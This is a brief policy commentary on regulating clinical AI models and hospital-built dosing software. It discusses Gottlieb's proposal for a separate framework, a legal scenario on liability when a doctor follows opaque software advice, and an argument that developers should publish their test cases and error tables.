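Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, as a compromise between regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan. The proposal concerns AI models, but hospitals that write their own dosing rules face a similar problem.

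The main objection to lighter regulation is that clinicians may have to rely on a product without knowing how it was tested. In Prictor's legal scenario, the developer trains doctors to use its software but doesn't tell them where the rules came from, how the software was tested or when it was last updated. A doctor follows the software's advice to prescribe a second beta-blocker, and the patient dies three days later. Prictor concludes that an Australian court would probably find the doctor in breach of the duty of care. The patient's estate would have a harder case against the developer, because it would first have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care.

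Stricter regulation would not necessarily give doctors better information. The FDA cleared endo.digital, yet the public summary does not disclose the tests behind it. Regulators could instead require every developer to publish its test cases, reference standard and full table of errors, while letting hospitals make small local changes without prior approval. A developer could still run a weak test, but a hospital pharmacist could see that it was weak before switching the software on.
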